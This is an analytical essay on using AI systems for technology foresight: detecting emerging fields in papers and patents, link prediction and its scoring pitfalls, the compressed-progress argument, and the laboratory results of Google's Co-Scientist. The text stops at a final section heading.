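# Using AI systems to identify new science and technology and their strategic consequences

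## What the task is and why people want AI to do it

Technology foresight is the practice of spotting new science and technology early and working out what it will change. Its most ambitious form concerns technical fields that do not exist yet or are only starting to form. A *technical field*, such as gene editing, is a body of methods and results around one kind of capability, with people working on it. A *candidate field* is a proposed or barely started field that nobody has checked yet. Governments and international bodies already do this work, which they call horizon scanning. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 such exercises from 2020 to 2025. Developers have recently begun using AI systems for parts of this work.

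The end product is a report on one candidate field. It should explain what the field is, why it might work, when it could arrive, and what its *strategic consequences* would be, meaning its effects on who can do what to whom in security, power, wealth or the long-term future. A passage in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies how society could cope with very fast AI progress, comes close to this form. It describes atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines build structures atom by atom by guiding reactive molecules into place. This might work because living cells already do something like it when they turn DNA into proteins, and synthetic biologists are learning to engineer parts of that machinery. If it did work, people could print semiconductors and targeted medicines, but also weapons, including "mirrored" bacteria that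 the human immune system could hardly fight. The passage gives no date or probability, and an official deciding whether to spend money this year would need both.

Teams of experts write longer documents on a similar plan. Each chapter of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2023) has an overview of one field, its key developments and an "over-the-horizon" view of technical and policy questions. These fields already exist, yet the review warns that their borders are porous and that different people classify similar research differently. That will matter when someone has to decide whether a predicted field has appeared.

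### Which steps software already does

To produce such a report, somebody has to find signs of the field in the published record, or propose it outright, then judge whether it could work and when, and then trace the consequences. Before anyone relies on the report, somebody also has to test the system on cases with known outcomes, check the individual report, and decide who may read it, since an accurate account of a new weapon can do harm by itself.

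Software for the finding step exists. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) introduces TechToken, a language model with extra training on patent texts. Patents carry codes from the International Patent Classification, and the first time two codes appear together marks a new combination of technologies. TechToken learns a numerical representation of each code from the patents around it, and uses the closeness of two representations to predict whether the codes will appear together. On patents outside its training data, it predicted first pairings substantially better than every baseline, including the much larger general model LLaMA 3.1. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (Sternfeld et al., 2025) uses language models to extract short statements from texts about how technologies are linked, and then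 looks for technologies that are converging. Both methods work with things that already have a code or a name, so when a new pairing hints at a new field, somebody still has to work out what that field would be.

AI systems have made the most progress at proposing new science in narrow areas. Researchers at MIT built a group of AI agents that proposes hypotheses in materials science, each much narrower than a whole field. The agents start from keywords, follow a path through a graph of scientific concepts and write a hypothesis, such as one about combining graphene with amyloid fibrils (a kind of protein fibre) in bioelectronic devices. A "Critic" model then lists the hypothesis's strengths and weaknesses and suggests pilot studies.

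The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest in which AI was better than people at judging start-ups, though one of the researchers warned that the setting was specific. *Deep Future* is a scenario-planning agent for exploring consequences. Its maker says it turns a news story about rare-earth minerals into scenarios, driving forces, early warning signals and points of leverage in about 15 minutes, and that a person would need days.

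Shaping Tomorrow, a foresight software company, advertises a use case close to the whole job, with automated scanning for early-stage science that might affect defence, followed by structured analysis of the implications. This is a vendor's description, and a buyer would want to see results. The Atlanta Regional Commission, a planning agency, has published an analysis of emerging technologies made with ChatGPT agent, a general-purpose tool. The analysis is realistic about hyped technologies (vertical farms keep failing, small modular reactors remain speculative), but it covers technologies that everyone in the field has already heard of.

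Professionals seem to use AI mostly to save labour. The World Economic Forum, working with the OECD, surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, who valued AI chiefly for taking over repetitive work. Many distrusted the content it produced, partly because of invented facts and partly because models draw on existing knowledge and are poor at looking forward. For candidate fields, the second problem is more serious than the first, because by definition little is known about them yet.

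MacAskill and Dalton (2026) posted *Announcing Deep Thought* on 1 April, evidently as a joke. They announced "the world's first fully automated macrostrategy researcher" and credited it with a perfect score on a test named Post-Humanity's Last Exam.

### Macrostrategy and crucial considerations

*Macrostrategy* is the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term prospects. The entry *Macrostrategy* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with pioneering the field. Macrostrategy enters technology foresight at the last step, when a report moves from describing a possible technology to recommending that people fund it or slow it down.

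The central concept is the *crucial consideration*, an idea or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, whereas an ordinary consideration would only adjust it. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of a hiker who is working out how much water to carry and which exact bearing to take, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all the earlier fine-tuning worthless.

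Such considerations can stack up and pull in opposite directions, and Bostrom calls the result a deliberation ladder. His example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the same candidate field as in Forethought's passage:

- Fund it, because it could bring better medicine, manufacturing and energy.
- Don't, because it could also give terrorists and armies new weapons of mass destruction.
- Fund it after all, because somebody will develop it anyway and responsible people had better get there first.
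- Add nothing, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money only shortens the time to prepare.
- Push hard now, because nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early runs for longer.
- Oppose it, because superintelligent AI could remove the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way round, so AI should come first.
- Don't oppose it openly, because that would alienate the scientists whose cooperation matters more.

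Bostrom sees no clear reason to think the reversals stop there. They come from arms races, timing and professional politics, and none depends on the chemistry. A system could therefore get the science of a candidate field entirely right and still recommend the opposite of what a longer analysis would. Readers can at least ask how many reversals an analysis went through before it reached its recommendation.

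80,000 Hours guesses in *Macrostrategy research* that only dozens of people do this kind of work full-time with AI in mind, which is one reason to want AI to help. The guide also says that it would be unwise to count on easy automation soon, and that researchers often cannot check their conclusions against reality. This weak feedback makes an AI system hard to train and a bad one hard to detect.

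### How people score forecasts

The other parts of a report allow more checking. Four terms from forecasting come up whenever somebody tries.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains nothing. Suppose a tester asks a 2026 model whether a Chinese laboratory would surprise Washington with a new AI model in early 2025. A correct answer would not show that the model can forecast, because the news was in its training data. *Backtesting with LLMs*, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts typical cutoffs 6 to 12 months in the past. Without special precautions, a tester can use only about that much recent history, while developments in technical fields can take decades.

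The *base rate* is how often things of a given kind happen. If 5 of 100 candidate fields become real within ten years, the base rate is 5 percent. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A system that gives each of the 100 fields a 5 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding which fields to watch. If a second system gives ten of the fields a 50 percent chance and the other ninety zero, and five of those ten become real, it is just as well calibrated and also narrows the search to ten fields.

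The *Brier score* reflects this difference. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The system that answers 5 percent every time scores (5 × 0.95² + 95 × 0.05²) / 100 = 0.0475, and its rival scores (10 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.025. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25, so 0.0475 can look impressive even though it took no knowledge beyond the base rate. When events are rare, a Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score from always answering with the base rate.

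### The argument from compressed progress

The simplest reason to automate this work is that there are too few people to do it. The Foresight Institute, which funds work on AI forecasting, points out that people cannot keep forecasts current across every technical domain and all their interactions, whereas software can run continuously. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a much stronger claim in a paper for Forethought. They think AI systems doing research could compress a century of technical progress into about a decade, in which case people would face decisions about new technologies faster than they could prepare for them.

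"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years to illustrate how little time people might have to make decisions if technology advanced much faster. The first atomic test then follows the discovery of fission by about 200 days. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. In practice human thinking would not speed up along with the technology, so the paper also describes a world where technology advances at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

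The argument starts from two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. AI research effort, measured as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much, grows much faster. On the paper's figures from March 2025, developers increase the computation in notable frontier training runs 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these make "effective" training compute rise more than tenfold a year. The cost of running a model of fixed ability also falls about tenfold a year, while the hardware available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Combined, these last two trends mean the population of AI researchers could grow 25-fold each year.

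This growth changes the overall pace of research once AI effort equals human effort. Forethought's authors expect that within two decades and consider it possible well within one. For the ten years after parity they give two scenarios:

| Growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | none | 2x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running models | 2x | 2.5x |
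| AI research effort (the product) | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort over the decade | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

How much effort would a century of progress take? More than a simple tenfold increase, because research has diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and people who work in parallel get in one another's way. Economists usually write this as

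growth rate of technology = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and δ is a constant. A λ below 1 stands for the crowding, and a positive β for the ideas getting harder to find. With a model of this family MacAskill and Moorhouse find that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. They then raise the bar to 10,000-fold, to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario clears it by a factor of a thousand.

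They describe AI effort as growing about 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400 percent and 4 percent. Measured by how often each doubles, the ratio is nearer 80. Their closing comparison also uses ten-billion-fold growth for what reads like the conservative case, but their own table gives ten-million-fold. Their conclusion holds after both corrections because the margin is so wide.

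Whether the assumptions hold is less clear. AI has to reach parity, and the evidence that it will comes largely from benchmarks. The authors admit that these are self-contained tasks with quick feedback, unlike real research. They also relied on a trend in which the length of task that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months. That trend has since sped up. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported a doubling time of a little over four months. Scaling also has to continue. They think training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before power and other limits constrain them, and they give roughly even odds that AI systems improving AI software would be enough on its own to set off accelerating progress.

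The most serious doubt about speed is that physical experiments may not keep up with thinking. Drug trials on people are hard to speed up, some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, and laboratories need equipment. If thinking becomes abundant while experiments do not, each extra unit of thinking adds less progress. Forethought replies that abundant thinking would go into designing far better experiments, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that robots could eventually run others. It also argues that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could deliver a century of progress in a decade even if particle physics and medicine stood still. Forethought thinks this much progress in a decade is more likely than not.

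The point about averages is fair, but it doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion. The destructive technologies the paper lists are bioweapons, drone swarms, larger nuclear arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing, and people have to build and test each of them. Proving a century's worth of theorems in ten years would barely change most of the decisions about these technologies. So whether people run out of time depends on which fields accelerate, and that has to be judged separately for each candidate technology.

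### The objection that finding is not the bottleneck

Even if new fields do come quickly, more warnings may not help. Maria Langan Riekhof, who spent decades in US intelligence, and Herb Lin, a cyber policy specialist, write in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (2026) that academic papers, patents and commercial activity already give "ample early warning" of technologies in development. They say leaders are often surprised anyway because they dismiss the signs, are distracted, or work in organisations that do not pass information along. For example, American analysts saw a Communist build-up before the Tet Offensive of 1968 but did not expect a major attack during the holiday.

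Their main example is DeepSeek R1, the AI model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. It shocked the US policy community, which had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, but most AI researchers took it calmly. In an interview that the Hoover Institution published, the interviewer recalls being with China specialists and people from AI companies when the news came. The China specialists were surprised, while the company people had been tracking DeepSeek for a while. Riekhof and Lin blame a lack of regular contact between officials and the researchers who had the more accurate picture. If they are right, a machine that found DeepSeek earlier would only have produced another document that nobody in government read.

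But Riekhof and Lin also call the case a failure of imagination. US export controls had reduced China's access to the best chips, and its engineers responded with hardware-aware software, an old technique that tailors programs to the exact machine they run on. Outside observers had assumed that better hardware was always the answer and did not consider this route. A candidate-generating system is meant to propose routes that experts have stopped thinking about. Another of the lab's examples, the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, does not fit the objection well either, because US intelligence was wrong about the timing and expected the bomb at least five years later.

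Arguing from famous surprises also ignores base rates. In hindsight, the papers and patents that pointed to R1 are easy to pick out, but nobody has counted those that looked just as promising in 2024 and led nowhere. An official who had acted on every promising one would have wasted most of the effort. Riekhof and Lin seem alert to this, since they describe sorting the data for the most consequential developments as "the fundamental challenge" and recommend AI for generating and analysing scenarios. At the lab's first retreat, in June 2026, participants did much the same task by hand, naming possible breakthroughs and tracing unplanned applications. The Hoover Institution stresses that they were looking for plausible paths, not specific forecasts. That is a reasonable way to get experts thinking more freely, but without probabilities the paths can't be scored for accuracy using a measure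 such as the Brier score.

The two positions imply different spending priorities. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about speed, the money should go into tools for finding and judging new developments now, while there is time to test them. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes several. If the problem is absorption, the money should go into the measures Riekhof and Lin recommend, which are standing contact between officials and researchers, an official whose job is to argue the contrary case, rehearsed response plans, and reviews of why leaders ignored a warning. If compressed progress leaves decision makers with the equivalent of an hour and forty minutes a day, a system that triples the number of reports makes the DeepSeek problem worse. To help, it would have to send them fewer reports, ranked by importance, each with a named person who has to respond.

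## Finding candidate fields in published papers and patents

A new technical field usually shows up in papers and patents before it has a settled name. Researchers start citing a handful of recent papers, move over from neighbouring topics, or combine subjects that nobody had combined before. Analysts search for these signs in three ways. Growth detection finds groups of papers that are growing unusually fast. Literature-based discovery looks for connections between two bodies of work whose authors do not read each other's papers. Link prediction estimates which pairs of concepts researchers will combine next.

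### Growth detection

From 2011 to 2017 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran FUSE, a programme meant to give analysts two to five years' warning of emerging technologies by analysing papers and patents in English and Chinese. *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), co-written by FUSE's founding manager, reports that the programme's main difficulty was defining success. After consulting likely users, FUSE settled on a rule of thumb that a list of predicted topics would be worth an analyst's time if a third of them became prominent and the list included half of all the topics that did.

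Weather forecasters combine these two requirements in one number, the Critical Success Index, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. FUSE's rule allows two false alarms and one miss for every hit, so the index must be at least 1 / (1 + 2 + 1), or 25 percent. Three-day forecasts of extreme weather commonly score slightly lower.

Klavans and his co-authors then built their own predictor and held it to the same standard. It works like this:

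1. Take about 40 million papers and sort them by citation, so that papers that cite one another end up in the same cluster. This gives roughly 100,000 clusters, each standing for a research community that works on one problem.
2. For each year, calculate each community's share of all published papers. Raw counts would mislead, because the database itself keeps growing.
3. Call growth exceptional if the share rises by more than 8 percent a year up to a target year three years ahead. The starting point is the community's earlier peak, so that a mere recovery from a dip does not count.
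4. Score every community on four indicators and flag those with the highest scores.

The formula for the score is

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × recency + 0.100 × shift in references + 0.113 × top journals

Stage is high when the community's share of papers is currently at its peak. Recency measures how new the community's papers are. The shift in references shows whether its authors have begun citing newer work than they used to, and the fourth term counts its papers in the 250 leading journals. Including the community's size as well as these four terms added almost nothing.

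In a forecast from 2014, the method met the FUSE standard in six of nine broad fields. In computing, 43 percent of the flagged communities later grew exceptionally, eight times the rate of about 5 percent among all computing communities. Eight of the ten highest-scoring communities grew as predicted, including software-defined networks and the internet of things. The method did worse in the social sciences and in sustainability research, where the researchers suspect that early signs appear first in popular media.

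These figures slightly overstate how well the method would work in a real forecast. The researchers set each list's length at 1.5 times the number of communities that grew, a number nobody would know in advance. They also fitted the four weights partly on the 2014 outcomes used in the test, but this probably matters little with only four weights and about 160,000 cases.

The good results cover only communities with at least 20 papers a year, which is a bigger problem for anyone looking for candidate fields. With smaller communities included, the method missed the standard in every year. Excluding them was reasonable, since a community that grows from five papers to seven in three years already counts as exceptional. But a field that is just starting is that small, and specialists will generally have a name for it by the time it passes 20 papers a year.

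New clusters are also slow to form. When the researchers added later papers to existing clusters, they assigned each paper to the cluster it cited most, so no new community could appear. This matters for fields like graphene. By their account, after physicists found a scalable way to make the material in 2004, people moved in from carbon nanotubes and other nearby topics, and communities built around applications such as batteries formed only later. Counting newcomers might reveal such a migration early, but the researchers say they have no indicator for people entering or leaving a community. They call this a promising area for future work.

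Their forecast from 2018 ranked generative adversarial networks first. This technique trains two neural networks against each other and was then the leading way to make synthetic images. The choice was sensible, but the field was already well known, with 964 papers in 2018. The transformer, the 2017 design that underlies today's language models, does not appear in the top ten labels.

### CSET's clusters and what six experts made of them

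The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, funded that work and keeps a public Map of Science built in a similar way. The map's underlying collection holds over 259 million publications. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) used the map to find research that might matter to the US Department of Defense.

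They started with the 34,387 of the map's 85,643 clusters that contained papers by authors at the department or its affiliates. From these they kept clusters where such a paper was central or highly cited, and where other clusters had cited the department's work. Next they kept those in the top fifth for citations from other clusters, which they took as a sign of ideas spreading towards applications. Finally, they used CSET's AI classifier, a program that labels papers by subject, to remove every cluster in which fewer than half the papers were about AI. That left 17 clusters, which six experts on military AI met to discuss.

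The experts were surprised by a fast-growing cluster on forged images and how to detect them. They also noticed that several robotics clusters together pointed to better navigation for drones. Some clusters, such as one on deep neural networks, were too general to be informative. Participants who already had wide personal networks for this kind of scouting benefited least from the exercise.

Probasco and Schoeberl noticed that large language models were missing from their results, two years after the release of ChatGPT. They attributed this to their selection criteria and to the delay between a discovery and the papers about it. CSET also re-sorts its map of research only every two years, so very new work can sit inside an older cluster. The map covers little Chinese-language work because of restrictions on Chinese databases, and some organisations do not publish their research at all. A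 department that starts from its own papers narrows the search further, because it will find research close to what it already does. Probasco and Schoeberl say that data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions.

### Swanson and the fish oil

Growth detection can only find subjects that people are already working on. In the 1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for connections that nobody was working on. If one literature links A to B, and another links B to C, then A may affect C even if no author has mentioned the two together. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge" because every piece is already published.

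Swanson's example, published in 1986, starts from Raynaud's syndrome (C), in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in the cold and cut off circulation. Medical papers reported that patients tended to have thick blood, platelets that clumped too easily and blood vessels that tightened too readily (the Bs). Swanson then searched for anything known to change these and found a separate literature on dietary fish oil (A). Those papers reported that fish oil made blood less thick, reduced clumping and relaxed blood vessels. The two sets of papers did not cite each other. Swanson therefore proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In 1989 doctors published a small controlled trial in which fish oil delayed attacks in patients with the primary form of the condition, but not in those whose Raynaud's resulted from another disease.

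The method is attractive mainly because it gives a reason for each link it proposes. Fish oil lowers exactly what is too high in the patients, so a doctor can check each step before paying for a trial. The method's weakness is that too many concepts can serve as B. *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of concepts built from 221,000 abstracts. Phrases like "mechanical property" and "x ray diffraction" connect nearly all the concepts in it. Of the concept pairs in the paper's test that no abstract had yet mentioned together, 43 percent were both already linked to some third concept. Only about one in 3,000 of these pairs became linked to each other over the next three years.

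So finding an A–B–C pattern means very little by itself. Someone has to discard the Bs that don't reflect a real link and check that the effects run in opposite directions, which Swanson did by reading. Different vocabularies can also hide a link. If nutritionists had used another term for the thickness of blood, a search for the shared word would have found nothing. The fish oil result was also a new use for a familiar substance, which is much less than a whole technical field with its own methods and capability.

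### Link prediction on a network of concepts

Link prediction covers every pair of concepts at once but doesn't explain its predictions. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) set it up as a contest called Science4Cast. They built a network whose nodes are about 64,000 concepts, such as "decision tree" or "image processing", extracted from 143,000 AI papers. Two concepts get a dated link when both appear in the title or abstract of the same paper.

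Links have dates, so past links can be used to train a model. According to *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts* (2022), one of the entries, entrants received the 2014 network and a set of unlinked pairs, and they knew which of those pairs had been linked by 2017. For every pair, they computed features such as how many links each concept had, how fast that number was rising and how many neighbours the two shared. A model learned which features went with a later link. Entrants then applied it to the 2017 network and ranked unlinked pairs by their chance of being linked by 2020. The winning entry, Lu's *Predicting Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence with Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (2022), combined a model built from decision trees with a neural network that works directly on the graph.

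The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen pair that did link above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the published comparison of ten methods, the best reached 0.93 for pairs that gained at least one link, and over 0.995 for pairs that appeared together in at least three papers. Krenn and colleagues call the second result "quasi-deterministic". They checked for leaked or duplicated data, found none, and offer no explanation for the pattern.

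Many new combinations of concepts are of no consequence, so *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) also predicts citations. Its system, Impact4Cast, covers some 38,000 concepts in optics and quantum physics, with links drawn from 21 million papers. Gu and Krenn trained it on pairs of concepts that were unlinked in 2016 and the citations those pairs had by 2019, then tested it on 2019 to 2022. It achieved an AUC of 0.948 at identifying pairs that would go from no link to at least 100 citations within three years.

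### Why a high score can mean very little

A model can easily get a high AUC using only the popularity of each concept. Suppose one concept in ten is popular, and "deep learning" is one of them. Researchers often publish the first paper combining deep learning with another concept. Say eight of ten newly linked pairs include a popular concept. Of ten unlinked pairs drawn at random, only about two will, because 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

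| | With a popular concept | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that linked | 8 | 2 |
| Pairs that did not | 2 | 8 |

A predictor that ranks every pair with a popular concept above every pair without one has an AUC of 0.80, although it has no information about which combinations make sense. Given one random pair from each row, it ranks the two correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With probability 0.32, both or neither include a popular concept, so it ranks them at random, which adds another 0.16. If the tester instead picks unlinked pairs of which eight in ten include a popular concept, the AUC drops to 0.50.

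The same thing happens on real networks. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 methods on 90 of them. One method, which multiplied the two nodes' numbers of links, averaged 0.83 and finished 13th. When the researchers matched the unlinked pairs to the linked pairs by number of links, it fell to 0.54 and came last. The methods had to recover hidden links rather than forecast new ones, so the exact figures don't carry over to Science4Cast. But Krenn and colleagues also found that adding up the two concepts' links beat some of the trained models.

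Gu and Krenn ran a test that helps separate the two kinds of knowledge. Using only pairs that did become linked, they had the model distinguish those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. The AUC fell from 0.948 to about 0.67. That is still better than guessing, but the drop suggests that much of the original score came from predicting whether a pair would link at all. When they ranked all 694 million unlinked pairs as of January 2023, the top suggestion was "renewable energy" with "cancer cell". They call it a very high-risk bet, but it looks more like two popular subjects that happened not to have been linked.

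The rarity of new links makes this worse. In the test by Marwitz and colleagues, only 307 of 2 million pairs became linked. Their best model had an AUC of 0.943 and found 253 of those links, but it flagged about 165,000 pairs to do so. About one flag in 650 was correct, which is ten times better than chance but still useless as a reading list. However, Marwitz and colleagues designed the model to rank pairs rather than give yes-or-no answers, and they preferred false alarms to missed ideas.

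A buyer of such a system should therefore ask how many of its top 100 suggestions came true, and how many a popularity ranking would have got right on the same data. It also helps to ask separately about distant pairs of concepts, because specialists are most likely to think of the close pairs themselves. In the materials network, 290 of the 307 new links joined concepts that already shared a neighbour.

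### What language models add

Marwitz and colleagues use language models at three points, the first of which is extracting concepts. Older systems pick out phrases by counting words, and people then clean up the list by hand. Marwitz's team trained LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, on 200 abstracts that people had labelled or corrected, then used it to extract concepts from the rest. The model can turn "Removal of Metal Impurities" into "metal impurity removal", so that different phrasings become one node.

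The second is the meaning of the concepts. A smaller language model trained on materials science turns each concept into a list of numbers that reflects the texts it appears in. This helped most with distant pairs. Seventeen of the new links joined concepts with no shared neighbour. A model that used only the shape of the network found one of them, and a model that used only the meanings found six. Seventeen is a very small sample, but people looking for new fields care most about links like these. TechToken, the patent model from the previous section, also relies on meaning to predict first pairings of patent codes.

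The third is choosing among the suggestions. A slightly weaker version of the system proposed 292 pairs to fit the research of ten materials scientists, who found 77 interesting and 99 nonsensical or incomprehensible. Most of the rest were already known or trivial. A language model also picked out promising pairs and wrote a short paragraph on how each might work. The scientists found 24 of its 53 picks (45%) interesting, compared with 26% of the suggestions as a whole.

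Several scientists dismissed a pair of phrases as nonsense, then changed their minds after reading the model's paragraph about it. Marwitz and colleagues count this in the method's favour, and they may be right, since the connection between two bare phrases can be hard to see. But a fluent paragraph can also make a bad idea sound good, and for most of these pairs nobody has yet run the experiments that would show whether the idea works. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drop the pairs and train models to write full proposals that resemble later papers.

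### What stays out of reach

Secret work is the most obvious gap, and perhaps the worst for strategic purposes. Occasionally a halt in publication is itself informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A system that looks for growth in publications would have listed fission as a declining field. Patents have a milder version of the problem, because patent offices generally keep applications confidential for 18 months.

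Better software can narrow the gaps caused by inconsistent vocabulary. Krenn and colleagues mention that "hyperbolic geometry" and "Bolyai–Lobachevskian geometry" are two names for the same thing. A network built from phrases has a node for each name and may predict a link between them, which would not be a discovery. Citation clusters don't depend on words, but they fail when two groups work on the same problem and never cite each other.

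New concepts are harder to find because link prediction can only join existing nodes, and a phrase becomes a node only after several papers have used it (at least three in the materials network, and six to nine in Impact4Cast). Krenn and colleagues list the generation of new concepts as an open problem. For example, before 2012 researchers studied CRISPR mainly as a way bacteria defend themselves against viruses. A good model might have predicted that "CRISPR" and "human cell" would soon appear in the same abstract. But that pair would also fit a study of infection, and a researcher would still have had to think of programming the bacterial system to cut DNA at a chosen place.

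## Having language models propose new technical ideas

Language models can describe ideas that have no name yet, whereas a network of concepts can only join phrases that authors already use. Anyone can get ten ideas from a model in about a minute, but most will be obvious, already published or wrong, even though all will be well written. Developers have therefore built systems that generate far more ideas than needed, and most of the work in these systems goes into discarding them.

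### Generating, criticising and ranking

Most of these systems run a loop like this:

1. Search the literature on the user's question and give the model the relevant papers.
2. Have the model write many candidate ideas.
3. Have another copy of the model, with instructions to act as a reviewer, check each idea for errors and for earlier publication.
4. Rank the ideas through pairwise contests, in which a model reads two ideas and picks the better one.
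5. Rewrite or combine the winners, add the new versions to the pool and return to step 3.

Google's Co-Scientist is a well-documented system for proposing hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes its six "agents", which are all the same Gemini 2.0 model with different instructions. One generates hypotheses, one reviews them, one runs contests between them and one rewrites the winners. Another groups near-duplicates, and the last looks for recurring criticisms and passes them to the other agents. A supervisor program divides computing power among the agents. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against literature and data.

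*Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026, along with a paper on a comparable system called Robin. According to Nature Asia (2026), both teams stress that a scientist would always be involved.

Gottweis and colleagues also tested how much the system's parts contribute. When the reviewing agent could search the web, the system stopped producing hypotheses that looked new but were implausible. When the ranking agent simulated a debate between two hypotheses before choosing, their order had less influence on its choice.

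The contests produce Elo ratings, like those used in chess. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if it had the lower rating. In the usual version, a hypothesis should win about 76 percent of its contests against one rated 200 points lower (1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 0.76). On 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run had higher ratings than early ones. On 15 hard goals from biomedical experts, Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than other models' answers and the experts' own best guesses.

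These ratings come from the system's own ranking agent, however, so they mostly show that Gemini rates the later hypotheses higher. Human experts favored Co-Scientist's output less strongly. For 11 of the 15 goals, they ranked it against the output of three ordinary models, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random ranking would give every system an average of 2.5, and with only 11 goals, a gap of 0.14 could easily be due to chance. Gottweis and colleagues say that the sample is too small for reliable conclusions.

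### What happened in the laboratory

Laboratory tests are better evidence, and Co-Scientist has several. The largest set comes from its search for existing drugs that could treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

| Task | What scientists tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukaemia | 5 drugs, which oncologists picked from the system's top 30 | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
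| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence in this leukaemia | 3 drugs, which experts picked from a ranked list | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drug combinations for leukaemia | 7 combinations | 5 worked better together than separately in one cell line, 3 in another, 2 in both |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | 3 targets, which experts picked from the top of the list | Drugs against 2 of them reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers |
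| How certain genetic elements spread between bacteria | The top-ranked hypothesis | It matched a result that the laboratory had not yet published |

Experts chose most of what was tested in the laboratory, so the hit rates reflect their judgement as much as the system's performance. The hit rates are also hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish. A fair comparison would include drugs that the oncologists picked without help, or drugs picked at random.

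The three successful existing drugs were not complete surprises either. Doctors had already tried one of them, binimetinib, in leukaemia patients whose earlier treatments had failed, and it had limited benefit. Co-Scientist proposed using it at the start of treatment instead. Another, cerivastatin, is a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew in 2001 after deaths from muscle damage.

KIRA6, the one success among the drugs with no earlier evidence, is a better test of novelty. It blocks a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Researchers had studied that protein in this leukaemia before, but not this compound, and the system rated the hypothesis as only moderately novel. In one leukaemia cell line, KIRA6 halved growth at 10 nanomolar, while a line of non-leukaemic cells needed 180. That 18-fold gap is desirable in a treatment, but two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and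 1,750 nanomolar. A dose high enough to halve growth in those two lines would slow the non-leukaemic cells even more.

Vorinostat, one of the drugs that reduced liver scarring, is already approved in the US to treat a type of cancer, so it could reach patients sooner. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) describes a later project in which Filippo Menolascina used Co-Scientist to look for drug combinations to treat liver disease.

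The bacterial result attracted interest because the answer was not yet public. Microbiologists had discovered how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, reach so many species of bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells and pick up tails from different phages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. The microbiologists gave Co-Scientist brief background and asked how the same pieces end up in several species. Within two days it ranked the right explanation first.

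Part of the answer had already been published. José Penadés, who led the work and also co-wrote the Co-Scientist paper, had reported with colleagues in 2023 that these elements take their tails from phages. The system still had to propose that they use the tails of several different phages to get into new hosts. That is still a good hypothesis, and the system had many others to choose from. But people who already knew the answer had picked the question, and choosing the right question can make the answer much easier to find.

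### Putting a price on hints

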